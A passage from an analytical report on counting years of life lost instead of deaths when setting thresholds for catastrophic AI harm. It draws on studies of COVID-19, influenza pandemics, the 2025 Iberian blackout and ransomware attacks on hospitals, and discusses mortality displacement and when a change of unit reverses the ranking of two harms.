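| Italian men, Hanlon and colleagues | 14.0 | 11.6 | 17% |
| Italian women, Hanlon and colleagues | 11.8 | 9.4 | 20% |
| Hungarians, Ferenci | 10.5 | 9.2 | 12% |

The Italian results remained similar when the researchers changed their assumptions about how illnesses cluster in the same person. The adjusted loss stayed between 11.1 and 13.5 years for men and between 9.2 and 10.9 years for women.

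The years lost varied widely around these averages. Men in their fifties with none of the conditions lost 35 years. Men over 80 lost 7.3 years if they had none of the conditions, 3.6 if they had five, and 1.6 if they had nine. The commentators' figure of one or two years was right for people over 80 with eight or more serious illnesses.

American results agree. Reif, Heun-Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the COVID-19 Mortality Burden in the United States*, used a microsimulation, which models the future health of individuals one at a time. According to Medical Xpress' *COVID-19 takes nine million years of life from people in the US* (2021), a news summary, they estimated that 38% of the first year's excess deaths were people who would otherwise have had an average or longer life expectancy for their group. The other 62% would have had a shorter one, which suggests that the victims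 were frailer than average, though not that most were close to death. The estimated total loss was 9.08 million years of life up to March 2021, just over half of it among people aged 25 to 64.

Adjusting for quality of life lowers the figures further. In *Estimating (quality-adjusted) life-year losses associated with deaths*, Briggs, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) raised the death rate at every age to reflect prior illness and counted each remaining year as less than a full one. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* reports their estimate for Americans who had died by July 2020 as between 6.1 and 10.2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per death. Its own unadjusted figure was 13.8 years, so the two adjustments together reduce the loss per death by between a quarter and just over half. Briggs and colleagues still concluded that fairly old patients with several illnesses could lose a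 substantial number of years.

These adjustments may not go far enough. Neither the Italian nor the Hungarian data recorded how severe each illness was. A bigger gap is that Hanlon and colleagues' survival model doesn't separate care home residents from other people of the same age and health. They did their analysis before the scale of deaths in British care homes became clear, and they think their estimates fit hospital patients better. In countries where the virus killed many care home residents, the true average was probably lower than these tables suggest, though nobody has shown that it was close to one or two years.

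Rubo and Czuppon (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Years of life lost estimates cannot always be taken at face value*. Averaging the remaining life expectancy of people who died produces a loss whether or not the suspected cause killed any of them. In their example, people in a town have started eating jackfruit, and a scientist suspects that it is deadly. She looks up the remaining life expectancy of every jackfruit eater who dies and finds an average loss of 10 years, even though the fruit is harmless. She would have found a similar number for umbrella owners who died.

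More detailed health records can't fully solve this. Even if a researcher closely matches each person who died with living people of the same age and health, that person is still the first of the group to die. Rubo and Czuppon applied this to Italy, where the average loss per death from all causes was 9.5 years for men and 8 for women. Subtracting those figures from the unadjusted COVID-19 estimates leaves 4.5 years for men and 4 for women.

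The researchers don't recommend those lower numbers either. Subtracting the full amount makes sense only if the suspected cause did nothing, as with the jackfruit, and no subtraction is needed when the cause is certain, as with a murder. COVID-19 falls between these cases because it often killed people in combination with other illnesses. The researchers suggest subtracting a fraction that depends on how uncertain the cause is, but they had no data to calculate that fraction, so they advise using YLL only to compare diseases.

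The excess-death studies answer much of this objection. If most people recorded as COVID-19 deaths would have died in 2020 anyway, total deaths would hardly have risen. Instead, the 31 countries studied by Islam and colleagues lost 28.1 million more years of life than expected. But these studies can't rule out that many victims would have died in 2021 or 2022, and they still use an ordinary life table to estimate the years lost to each extra death. The studies that adjust for illness are the best evidence on that question.

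### Which comparisons changed

Counting years of life lost (YLL) instead of deaths changes which countries appear to have suffered most. The table ranks the 20 countries from worst to least affected, using figures from Williams and colleagues, with YLL based on the world's highest life expectancies.

| Country | Deaths per 1,000 people | Rank by deaths | YLL per 1,000 people | Rank by YLL | Years per death |
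|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2.39 | 1 | 33.0 | 3 | 13.8 |
| Belgium | 2.20 | 2 | 26.6 | 6 | 12.1 |
| Moldova | 2.19 | 3 | 49.6 | 1 | 22.7 |
| Romania | 1.77 | 7 | 35.2 | 2 | 19.9 |
| Switzerland | 1.20 | 12 | 14.9 | 14 | 12.3 |
| Ukraine | 1.20 | 13 | 25.4 | 8 | 21.2 |

Belgium and Moldova had almost the same death rate, but Moldova lost nearly twice as many years of life per person because its victims were younger. Switzerland and Ukraine differed in a similar way. The choice of life table also affects the ranking. With national life expectancies, Romania would rank fourth and Ukraine tenth.

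The United States also looks worse when the count is in years of life lost. Islam and colleagues had found earlier that nine countries, including Lithuania, Poland and Spain, had higher excess death rates than the United States in 2020. When they counted excess years lost per person, only Lithuania of the nine still had a higher rate. Deaths among people under 65 accounted for 62% of the fall in American men's life expectancy, compared with 26% in Spain.

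Men lost more years of life than women in nearly every study. In the 81 countries studied by Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues, men lost 45% more years, mostly because 1.39 men died for each woman. Men died younger, at 71.3 on average compared with 75.9 for women, but women of a given age can expect to live longer, so the average loss per death was nearly equal, at 15.7 years for men and 15.1 for women.

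The gap was wider in two other studies. Men lost 60% more years than women in the excess-death estimates from Islam and colleagues, and 80% more in the 17-country study with the cut-off at 80. Using the same cut-off for both sexes exaggerates the gap, as Pagola Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge, because women tend to outlive men and the method leaves out their extra years. Espinosa and colleagues found no systematic difference between the sexes, but their totals are too doubtful for this to be strong evidence.

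Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues found that in rich countries hit hard by COVID-19, the disease took 2 to 9 times as many years of life as influenza does in a typical season, and 2 to 8 times as many as road accidents. It took a quarter to a half as many years as heart disease in those countries, but one to two times as many in Latin America.

People who die on the roads are usually much younger than people who die of COVID-19, so the pandemic's lead over road accidents would be larger in deaths than in years of life lost. The comparison with heart disease should depend less on the unit, because Hanlon and colleagues cite a British figure of 11.6 years lost per death from coronary heart disease, close to their own estimates for COVID-19. Ratios like these are also more reliable than totals, because victims of influenza and heart disease tend to have other illnesses too, so the same bias affects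 both sides of the comparison.

Islam and colleagues compared 2020 with 2015, a bad influenza year, and found that excess loss of life was 5.5 times as large in 2020. Even a pandemic year that was mild by historical standards would presumably look severe next to ordinary influenza, whether measured in deaths or years of life lost.

The ranking of COVID-19 and the Second World War does depend on the unit. *Covid-19*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, estimated that the pandemic had so far taken 1.5 million years of life in the UK, at about 10.5 years per death, which implies about 143,000 deaths. It estimated that the civilians killed in the war lost 2.1 million years. If they lost around 30 years each, there were about 70,000 of them. (Full Fact used the fact that a 40-year-old in 1940 could expect to live to about 72.) The pandemic therefore caused about twice as many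 deaths as the war did among civilians, but roughly 30% fewer lost years of life.

### Illness among survivors

Survivors also lost healthy time, especially those with long COVID, whose symptoms last for months after infection. How much this adds to the total depends mainly on the number of infections per death.

*Cost-effectiveness of a whole-area testing pilot of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, a British modelling study, counts 7.24 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) lost per death, which is 9.97 years multiplied by 0.726, the average quality of life of people over 75. It assumes that 10% of cases lead to long COVID, with 0.15 QALYs lost in each, equivalent to six months of moderate fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain and fatigue). For a case without complications, it counts only 0.0009 QALYs lost, about as much as a week of asthma.

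The table applies these values to 1,000 cases at three illustrative death rates. It leaves out the extra harm to people who were hospitalized and recovered.

| Deaths per 1,000 cases | QALYs lost to deaths | QALYs lost to illness | Share from illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.4 | 15.9 | 18% |
| 5 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 31% |
| 1 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 69% |

When the death rate is similar to that of the first wave in an unvaccinated, elderly population, deaths account for most of the loss. As vaccines and better treatment lower the death rate, illness can account for more of the loss than deaths do, even if long COVID is no more common than before.

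The share also depends on how long people stay ill, which researchers could only guess early in the pandemic. *A model framework for projecting the prevalence and impact of Long-COVID* estimates that survivors in the UK would lose about 300,000 QALYs in the first year after infection and about 558,000 over ten years. Nearly all the increase comes from an estimated 90,000 people with permanent injuries, whose losses grow from about 29,000 QALYs in the first year to 286,000 over ten years. At 7.24 QALYs per death, the survivors' losses equal about 41,000 deaths over one year and 77,000 over ten. The UK had recorded 126,370 deaths by 23 March 2021.

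The average loss in this model is 0.0075 QALYs per infection over the first year, about half the loss per case in the testing study. Using this estimate in the table would lower the share from illness to between 9% and 51%.

*The COVID-19 pandemic and health-related quality of life* gives a much larger estimate, based on a survey in 13 countries. It extrapolates the differences in people's self-reported quality of life a year into the pandemic to whole populations. In the median country, excluding China, the QALYs lost through ill health were 5 to 11 times those lost through deaths, depending on whether a death counted as a loss of 6.5 or 3.2 QALYs. The ratio was 3 to 7 in the UK and 97 to 197 in India.

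The survey is better evidence about the whole experience of the pandemic, including the effects of lockdowns, than about COVID-19 as an illness, so these ratios don't measure the non-fatal share of the disease itself. Loneliness, lost income and cancelled medical appointments can all lower people's answers on a quality-of-life survey, even if they never caught the virus. In a country as large as India, a small difference in the average answer adds up to about 101 million QALYs, compared with 160,441 recorded deaths.

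## The ages of the dead in biological, infrastructure and other harms

People who died of COVID-19 lost roughly 9 to 16 years of life on average, a fairly low figure because most of them were old. Biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, which most AI thresholds cover, could kill people of very different ages. The best evidence on who would die comes from influenza pandemics, power cuts and ransomware attacks on hospitals, although none of those was an AI incident.

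Some studies give the ages of the dead but not the years of life lost. Interpolating between the ages listed earlier from the GBD life table gives a rough conversion. A person who dies at 27 loses about 62 years, at 37 about 52, at 62 about 28, and at 76 about 17. A national life table would give lower figures.

### Influenza in 1918 and 2009

Most infections kill mainly the very young and the very old, so a graph of death rates by age usually looks like a U. *Human determinants of age-dependent patterns of death from infection* lists only two documented exceptions to the usual patterns, both pandemics. One is the influenza of 1918 and 1919, which killed about 50 million people. Death rates were high among small children and the old, as usual, but also among adults aged 25 to 34, which turned the U into a W. Death rates from ordinary influenza in 1912 and 1924 formed a U.

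According to *1918 Influenza*, death rates from influenza and pneumonia among people aged 15 to 34 were more than 20 times higher in 1918 than in previous years. Nearly half of those who died in the pandemic were between 20 and 40. People under 65 accounted for more than 99% of the excess influenza deaths, compared with 36% in the 1957 pandemic and 48% in the 1968 one.

Gagnon, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Age-Specific Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, found that mortality in Canadian and American records peaked at exactly age 28. They attribute the peak to exposure to influenza early in life. If they are right, the ages of the dead depended on what people born around 1890 had lived through, as well as on the virus.

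Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, put the median age of the 1918 dead at 27, which is enough to set a lower limit on the years lost per death. Half the victims were 27 or younger, and by the GBD table each of them lost at least 62 years. Nearly all the others were under 65 and lost at least 25.7 years. The average on that table is therefore more than 40 years per death, and probably well above it. A life table from the period would give a smaller loss, because an American aged 28 in 1918 could not expect to live to almost 90. The modern table is still better for estimating the loss from a similar pandemic now.

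The influenza pandemic of 2009 also killed mostly younger people, and Viboud and colleagues calculated the years lost directly. They did it in three steps:

- They estimated the number of American deaths from May to December 2009. Surveillance in 122 cities showed what share of weekly deaths came from pneumonia and influenza, and data from 1999 to 2006 showed how that share related to the final national count of excess deaths.
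- They took the ages of the dead from 468 laboratory-confirmed deaths in several countries. The mean age was 37, and more than 85% of the victims were under 60.
- They multiplied the deaths at each age by American life expectancy in 2000, without discounting or age weights.

The first step gave about 7,500 deaths when it included only those coded as pneumonia or influenza, and about 44,100 when it included excess deaths from every cause. These deaths amounted to 334,000 and 1,973,000 years of life lost, or about 45 years per death in both cases.

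That agreement is misleading because Viboud and colleagues applied the same 468 ages to both counts, which probably cover different people. The higher count includes deaths in which influenza worsened a chronic illness, and those victims are likely to be older than people whose infection a laboratory confirmed. If so, 45 years lost per death is too high for the 44,100.

A Dutch study, *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, avoided the problem by estimating the ages of the dead from all deaths in the country. It measured how closely weekly deaths in each age group rose and fell with reports of influenza-like illness from 1999 to 2010, adjusting for hot and cold weather and for another common respiratory virus.

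For the 2009 pandemic, the Dutch researchers estimated 612 deaths and 15,845 years of life lost, or about 26 years per death. For an average seasonal epidemic, they estimated 1,956 deaths and 17,908 years lost, or about 9 years per death. Much of the difference comes from deaths among children under five, an estimated 77 in the pandemic compared with 16 in an average season. If each of those 77 children lost about 80 years, they account for nearly 40% of the years lost in the pandemic. People aged 75 and over, who usually account for most influenza deaths, died in far smaller numbers than normal.

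The two methods give 45 and 26 years of life lost per death from the same virus. Part of the gap may be a real difference between the two countries, but 26 is the better figure for a full count, which includes deaths that no laboratory confirmed. That figure is still imprecise, because the Dutch estimate of deaths ranges from 266 to 958.

### The age profile of an engineered pathogen

Nobody can know in advance which ages an engineered pathogen would kill. Even within influenza, the typical age at death was 27 in 1918, 37 in 2009, 62 in 1968, and 76 in ordinary American seasons. An analyst in early 1918 who relied on the previous decades would have predicted a U-shaped curve, with death rates highest among the very young and the old, and missed the deaths among young adults.

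In the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers had a usable age profile of the dead by August, several months in, and only because 468 people had already died and been tested. They would have no earlier outbreaks of an engineered pathogen to learn from. If early exposure affected who died in 1918, even complete knowledge of the pathogen would not be enough to predict the ages of the dead, because each generation's immune history would also matter.

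An assessor who wants to express a biological risk in years of life lost therefore needs a range. A thousand deaths would mean about 9,000 years of life lost with the age profile of Dutch seasonal influenza, 16,000 with Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues' figure for COVID-19, and 45,000 with the American figure for the 2009 pandemic. Using only the COVID-19 figure, because it is recent and well studied, would be a guess that the next pandemic will also kill few young people.

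### Who dies in a power cut

During power cuts, people die of carbon monoxide poisoning from generators and heaters, in fires started by candles, and in crashes at junctions where the traffic lights are out. Others die because a ventilator stops, an ambulance comes late or a pharmacy stays shut. Investigators can usually identify the victims of a fire or a poisoning, but a death from a delayed ambulance tends to be counted only in estimates of excess deaths.

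The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal, and fires or fumes of the kind described above caused four of them. Konstantinoudis and Riou looked for uncounted deaths in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (2026). They trained a statistical model on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, then used it to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout, taking account of temperature, public holidays and COVID-19.

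In Spain, 167 more people died than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after, a rise of 2.4%. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 28 and 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the 167. Portugal had no clear rise overall, although 25 more men under 65 died than expected, possibly because of accidents or chance.

An earlier analysis by Spain's own mortality monitoring system found nearly the same total but different ages. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 below normal to 330 above it. They found the largest rise, 94 deaths, among people aged 65 to 84, and only 32 among those aged 85 and over. (Their abstract gives the rise for the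 65-to-84 group as 7.9%, but 94 deaths on an expected 1,359 is 6.9%, as their results table has it.)

Neither study calculates years of life lost. A rough estimate can assume that everyone in the oldest group died at 85, everyone in the middle group at 75, and everyone under 65 at 45. With the GBD table, this gives an average of 16 years lost per death in Konstantinoudis and Riou's study and 17 in the monitoring system's study. The averages are close partly by chance. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate 18 excess deaths under 65, which account for 30% of the years lost in their study, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true number could be zero. Without the under-65s in either study, the averages fall to 13 and 16.

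García-García and colleagues are also more doubtful that the blackout caused the deaths. They compared the three-day excess with the same measure for 162 spring days over six years, and it ranked twelfth. An excess at least that large therefore occurs about one time in fourteen without any blackout. The Konstantinoudis and Riou model makes more detailed adjustments, and its result is easier to distinguish from chance, but its lower limit is only 28 deaths.

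The counting method would have legal consequences. If an AI agent had caused the blackout in a cyberattack, the confirmed deaths would be far below California's threshold, but the excess-death estimate would be more than three times that threshold. A court would have to decide whether a statistical estimate with no named victims can prove that more than 50 people died.

Older people also seem to have been at greater risk in other power cuts. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City, an increase of 28%. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable, and by the GBD table a death in that age range counts as about 19 to 26 years of life lost. Suggested reasons include stopped lifts and subways, which forced frail people to climb stairs and walk, and longer waits for ambulances. Konstantinoudis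 and Riou report that accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%. Accidents probably kill younger people on average, so a single typical age may hide two groups of victims.

The effect of power outages on deaths varies widely. In New York between 2002 and 2014, deaths rose by 2 to 6% in the one to three days after smaller outages. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise of about 11% over three days for an outage after a 2019 typhoon in Tokyo, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found little effect on mortality. Heat or cold during an outage can add deaths from heatstroke, hypothermia and strain on the heart. The Iberian blackout happened in mild weather, which may partly explain its modest toll.

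### Mortality displacement

Mortality displacement, also called harvesting, could affect all of these estimates. It occurs when some of the victims would have died within days or weeks anyway, and it affects years of life lost much more than the number of deaths.

Suppose a power cut kills 100 people aged 85 in three days, 60 of whom would otherwise have died about two weeks later. The death count over those three days is still 100. An analyst who uses the GBD table counts 10 years lost for each person, or 1,000 in total. But the 60 lost only about 2 years between them and the other 40 lost 10 years each, so the true total is about 402 years, or about 4 per death.

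More generally, if a share s of the victims lose only a short time t, and the rest lose L years, then:

Years per death = s × t + (1 − s) × L

When t is a few weeks, the first term is close to zero, so the years lost per death fall in proportion to the displaced share. The short-term death count stays the same.

Over a full month, the 60 missing deaths later on cancel the 60 early ones, so the excess falls from 100 to 40. Those 40 people lost 10 years each, so the total is still about 400 years, the same as for 100 deaths at an average of 4 years. Years of life lost, if an analyst could measure them correctly, would therefore depend much less on the period of counting than the number of excess deaths does. In practice, the ordinary life table badly overstates them in the short period because it doesn't show who was about to die.

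Konstantinoudis and Riou think displacement of very frail people is a plausible explanation for the drop in Spain's excess deaths, from 167 over three days to 72 over the whole week. The interval for the weekly figure runs from 202 deaths below normal to 319 above. If displacement explained the entire drop, 57% of the 167 would have died within days anyway, and the average loss of life would fall from about 16 years to 7.

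Konstantinoudis and Riou's figures by age don't fit displacement well, though. Displacement should push deaths below normal later in the week mainly among the very old, but the estimated excess among people aged 85 and over rose from 99 after three days to 127 after seven. The overall drop came from younger groups. Deaths went from 50 above normal to 26 below among people aged 65 to 84, and from 18 above to 36 below among those under 65. The intervals are wide enough to allow almost any explanation, and Konstantinoudis and Riou also suggest that adding four ordinary days to a short event mostly adds noise.

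Evidence from the United States gives little sign of displacement over the first month. According to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, Anderson and Bell's study of the 2003 blackout found that the risk of death in New York stayed high throughout the month. If displacement had been strong, the risk should have dropped below normal once the frailest people had died.

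That paper is about Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, where power loss was associated with a rise in deaths of roughly 25% after seven days and 10% after 30 days. The number of extra deaths grew even though the percentage fell. If residents normally die at a steady rate, a 25% rise over seven days equals about 1.75 days' worth of normal deaths, and a 10% rise over 30 days equals 3 days' worth. Few of the early deaths can therefore have been displaced from later in the month.

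Displacement over several months is still possible, especially in nursing homes, and a study that stops at 30 days can't detect it. Nursing home residents are also frailer than the life table assumes. For a long power cut that mostly kills people in care, fewer than 10 years of life lost per death is a better assumption than the 13 to 17 from the Spanish age groups.

### Ransomware and hospital deaths

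In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them. When the target is a hospital, doctors may lose access to patient records, scans and drug systems for days. Attacks on hospitals are the closest existing evidence on one harm that AI laws mention, cyberattacks that kill people.

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied how ransomware attacks on hospitals affected patients in the United States. An earlier draft of the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes the design in detail. The researchers listed 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021, of which 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. They linked the hospitals to bills from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

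Attacked hospitals tend to be larger and to have higher death rates in normal times, so comparing them directly with other hospitals would mislead. The researchers therefore compared changes in death rates. At each attacked hospital, they measured the difference between patients who were already there when the attack began and patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks. They then subtracted the corresponding difference at hospitals in the same state but in another hospital market. As a check, they repeated the comparison using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

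Patients already in hospital when the attack began are a good group to study, because they couldn't have chosen another hospital in response to it. Outcomes for patients who arrived afterwards are harder to interpret, because hospitals turn ambulances away during an attack and treat a different mix of people.

The appendix by Neprash and colleagues on ransomware attacks reports that the in-hospital death rate, normally about 3.7%, rose by 1.27 percentage points in the main comparison and 1.40 in the check. This matches the 34 to 38% increase in the abstract, which is reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Without the two largest attacks, the increases are slightly smaller, at 1.15 and 1.26 points.

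The earlier draft reported smaller increases of 0.77 and 1.2 points, the first only marginally significant. The published version compares attacked hospitals with a more closely matched group, which probably explains most of the change. The draft also reported larger increases in the 31 most severe attacks, where hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care (1.3 to 1.9 points), and among Black patients (2.2 to 2.3 points).

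The study is of limited use for estimating years of life lost, partly because it doesn't give the average age of the patients who died. Medicare inpatients at the attacked hospitals were 74 on average, and a death at 74 counts as about 19 years lost in the GBD table. Hospital patients are sicker than other people their age, and those who die in hospital are sicker still, so the real loss per death was probably well below that.

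The second is displacement. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in the proportion of patients who died within 30 days. Perhaps many of the extra victims would have died within the month anyway, in which case they lost a few weeks each. Perhaps the attack kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have died at home or in a hospice, which moved some deaths without hastening them. Or the study may have been too imprecise to detect a lasting increase. The estimates for 30-day deaths were 0.17 and 0.29 percentage points, with standard errors above 0.5, so a true rise as large as the one in hospital deaths would be compatible with the data. The study therefore shows a clear increase in deaths in hospital, but the loss per death could be anywhere from a few weeks to many years.

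The attacked hospitals each admitted about 3,300 Medicare patients in 2019, or 64 a week. The largest attack in the draft hit 22 hospitals. If patients stayed a week on average, each hospital would have had about 64 Medicare patients in bed when the attack began, and the published estimates would imply 18 to 20 extra deaths. That is fewer than 50, but it leaves out younger patients, people who arrived later, and serious injuries.

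Medicare data cover few of the youngest people an attack might harm. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, lists newborns and obstetric, stroke, trauma and cancer patients among the groups at risk. Under the GBD table, one newborn death would add more than 84 years of life lost, as much as the deaths of eight people aged 85. The review records harms to these groups but can't show how common deaths are among them.

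Evidence on neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already admitted there, although those hospitals took in most of the diverted patients. The review cites a study of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, in which the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Both findings can be true, because a crowded emergency department is more likely to harm someone who needs treatment within minutes than someone already on a ward.

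Attacks also vary in how much care they disrupt. In the American study, patient numbers fell by 17 to 24% in the first week. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, total admissions at directly infected English hospitals fell by only about 6% a day, and total activity across the whole health service didn't change significantly (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*).

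### Road crashes, suicides and war

In road crashes and suicides, unlike in power cuts, investigators usually know each victim's name and age. They can look up the victim's remaining life expectancy directly, and displacement hardly matters. Deciding whether an AI system caused the death is harder.

An automated vehicle may be involved in a fatal crash without being responsible for it, for instance if another driver hits it. Until an investigation determines responsibility, a crash record shows only that the vehicle was involved. Crash victims are often young, and a person killed at 25 loses 64 years of life by the GBD table. But if a fleet killed 60 people in separate crashes over a year, the single-incident rule in SB 53 would probably exclude those deaths, whatever the victims' ages.

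Cause is even harder to establish for suicide. Families have sued, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. These are one side's claims, and a finding by a court or coroner would be much stronger evidence. Even then, it could be unclear whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

When the unit is years of life lost, wrongly including or excluding a death changes the total more if the person was young. A death at 15 counts for about 74 years in the GBD table, so a mistake about one 15-year-old shifts the total as much as the same mistake about seven people aged 85. Giving a death less weight because the person had depression would face the objection that Wyper and colleagues raised.

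The ages of people killed in war depend on who is fighting and how. Combat can kill young soldiers, while disease during a war is more likely to kill small children and old people, so the average age could move either way. Full Fact's wartime comparison counts about 30 years lost per British civilian death, but it assumes an age of about 40 instead of using records of the victims' ages. SB 53 would also leave out many military deaths because it excludes lawful federal government activity.

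The table sets out the evidence for each harm. A blank cell means that no source gives a figure.

| Harm | Evidence | Typical age of the dead | Years per death | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | *1918 Influenza*; Viboud and colleagues | 27 (median) | More than 40, by the GBD table | The table is modern and the victims were not |
| Influenza, 1968, United States | Viboud and colleagues | 62 (mean) | | 48% of excess deaths were under 65, so the mean hides a wide spread |
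| Influenza, 2009, United States | Viboud and colleagues | 37 (mean) | 45 | Ages come only from laboratory-confirmed deaths |
| Influenza, 2009, Netherlands | *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* | | 26 | Between 266 and 958 deaths |
| Seasonal influenza, Netherlands | *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* | | 9 | Deaths range from 0 to 3,990 a season |
| Engineered pathogen | | | | No age profile before an outbreak |
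| Iberian blackout, 2025, Spain | Konstantinoudis and Riou; García-García and colleagues | 85 and over, or 65 to 84 | 13 to 17, by the GBD table, before any allowance for frailty | Chance and displacement |
| New York blackout, 2003 | *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* | 65 to 74 (most vulnerable group) | | Accident victims may have been younger |
| Power loss in Florida nursing homes | *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* | | | Displacement beyond 30 days |
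| Ransomware attacks on hospitals | Neprash and colleagues; McGlave and colleagues | 74 (mean of all Medicare inpatients) | | Whether victims lost weeks or years; few patients under 65 |
| Crashes involving automated vehicles | | | | Whether the vehicle was responsible |
| Suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part | | | | Whether the chatbot contributed |
| War, British civilians, 1939–45 | Full Fact | About 40 (assumed) | About 30 (assumed) | No ages of actual victims |

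## When the unit changes which harm ranks worse

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths sometimes reverses the ranking of two harms and sometimes doesn't. One comparison shows which. Call the harm with more deaths A and the other B. Write D for the number of deaths and y for years per death, so that each harm's YLL is D × y. B is worse in years of life lost when:

D(B) × y(B) > D(A) × y(A)

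Dividing both sides by D(B) × y(A) gives the condition for a reversal:

y(B) ÷ y(A) > D(A) ÷ D(B)

Harm A may cause more deaths than harm B but fewer years of life lost. This happens only if the ratio of B's years lost per death to A's is larger than the ratio of A's deaths to B's.

Suppose harm A kills 60 people who each lose 10 years of life, and harm B kills 40 people who each lose 60. A is worse counted by deaths, but B is worse counted by years lost, 2,400 to 600. B's victims each lose 6 times as many years, which outweighs A's 1.5 times as many deaths. A would have to kill more than 240 people to be worse in both units. Discounting future years at 3% a year reduces the ratio of years lost per death from 6 to 3.2, and then about 130 deaths would be enough.

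The ages of the dead limit how much switching from deaths to years of life lost can change a ranking. On the GBD table, a newborn loses 88.9 years and an 85-year-old loses 10, a ratio of about nine. Real events kill people of mixed ages, so their averages differ less. The influenza and COVID-19 estimates above mostly range from about 9 to 45 years per death, a ratio of five. If one epidemic kills ten times as many people as another, it will almost certainly rank worse in either unit.

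Mortality displacement breaks that limit. The American hospital data can't rule out that the extra patients who died during ransomware attacks lost only three weeks of life each. If so, one death at 25 would account for more lost years of life than 1,000 of their deaths.

### Which pairs reverse

The 1918 influenza took more than 40 years of life per death on the GBD table. The closest comparable figure for COVID-19 is 15.3 years, from Williams and colleagues' data with the world's highest life expectancies, so the 1918 influenza took at least 2.6 times as many years per death. It ranks worse in either unit because it killed far more people as well as younger ones. But the unit would change the ranking of two future pandemics if one had COVID-19's age profile and killed 2 million people, and the other had the 1918 profile and killed 1 million. The first would take about 31 million years of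 life and the second more than 40 million.

A pandemic ranks as worse than a short power cut whether the unit is deaths or years of life lost. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues counted almost 1.3 million COVID-19 deaths, while Spain had 167 excess deaths after the Iberian blackout. The years lost per death are nearly the same, so the pandemic is thousands of times worse in either unit. A blackout that lasted for weeks might kill a different mix of people, but the Iberian one was too short to show what that mix would be.

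Power cuts and attacks that kill young people rank much closer together. If an attack on a school killed 40 pupils aged 15, they would lose about 74 years each, or 2,960 in total. The 167 deaths from the Spanish blackout, at 16 years each, come to about 2,670. The school attack is slightly worse in years lost, although the blackout killed four times as many people. This order depends on the estimate of blackout deaths, which runs from 28 to 300. At 300 the blackout is worse in both units, and at 28 the school attack is worse in both.

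In *Comparison of years of life lost to 1,565 suicides*, Ljung, Grünewald and colleagues (2022) compared an estimated 1,565 suicides in Sweden in 2020 with 10,650 COVID-19 deaths, and found that each suicide took four times as many years of life as a COVID-19 death. COVID-19 still took about 1.7 times as many years in total, because its deaths outnumbered suicides by 6.8 to 1. But suicides happen every year, and two years of them at the same rate would have taken more years of life than COVID-19 did in 2020. The ranking can therefore depend on the period an analyst picks.

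| Harm with more deaths | Harm with fewer deaths | Ratio of deaths | Ratio of years per death | Worse in years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people losing 10 years each | 40 people losing 60 years each | 1.5 | 6 | The 40 deaths |
| Pandemic like COVID-19, 2 million deaths | Influenza like 1918, 1 million deaths | 2 | More than 2.6 | The influenza |
| COVID-19 in 81 countries | Iberian blackout in Spain | About 7,700 | About 1 | COVID-19 |
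| Iberian blackout in Spain | School attack, 40 pupils aged 15 | 4.2 | 4.6 | The school attack, narrowly |
| COVID-19 in Sweden, 2020 | Suicide in Sweden, 2020 | 6.8 | 4 | COVID-19 |
| Average influenza season, Netherlands | 2009 influenza pandemic, Netherlands | 3.2 | 2.8 | The average season, narrowly |

The ranking of the Dutch pair would reverse if the 2009 pandemic had killed 958 people, the top of its range, instead of the central estimate of 612.

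### Putting damage in the same unit

California's threshold also covers a harm that costs more than $1 billion and kills nobody. Neither unit can rank such a harm against one that kills people. The economist Ilan Noy built an index that can, by turning deaths, injuries and financial losses into life-years. Doan and Noy (2021), in *A Comprehensive Measure of Lifeyears Lost due to COVID‐19 in 2020*, set out the formula, which in simpler notation is:

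Life-years lost = M × (92 − A) + N × 0.054 × 3 + 0.25 × Y ÷ P

- M is the number of deaths and A the age at death. The formula uses a life expectancy of 92 for every country.
- N is the number of people hurt, made homeless or otherwise affected. Noy gives each a disability weight of 0.054, which the World Health Organization uses for anxiety about a diagnosis, and assumes three years to recover.
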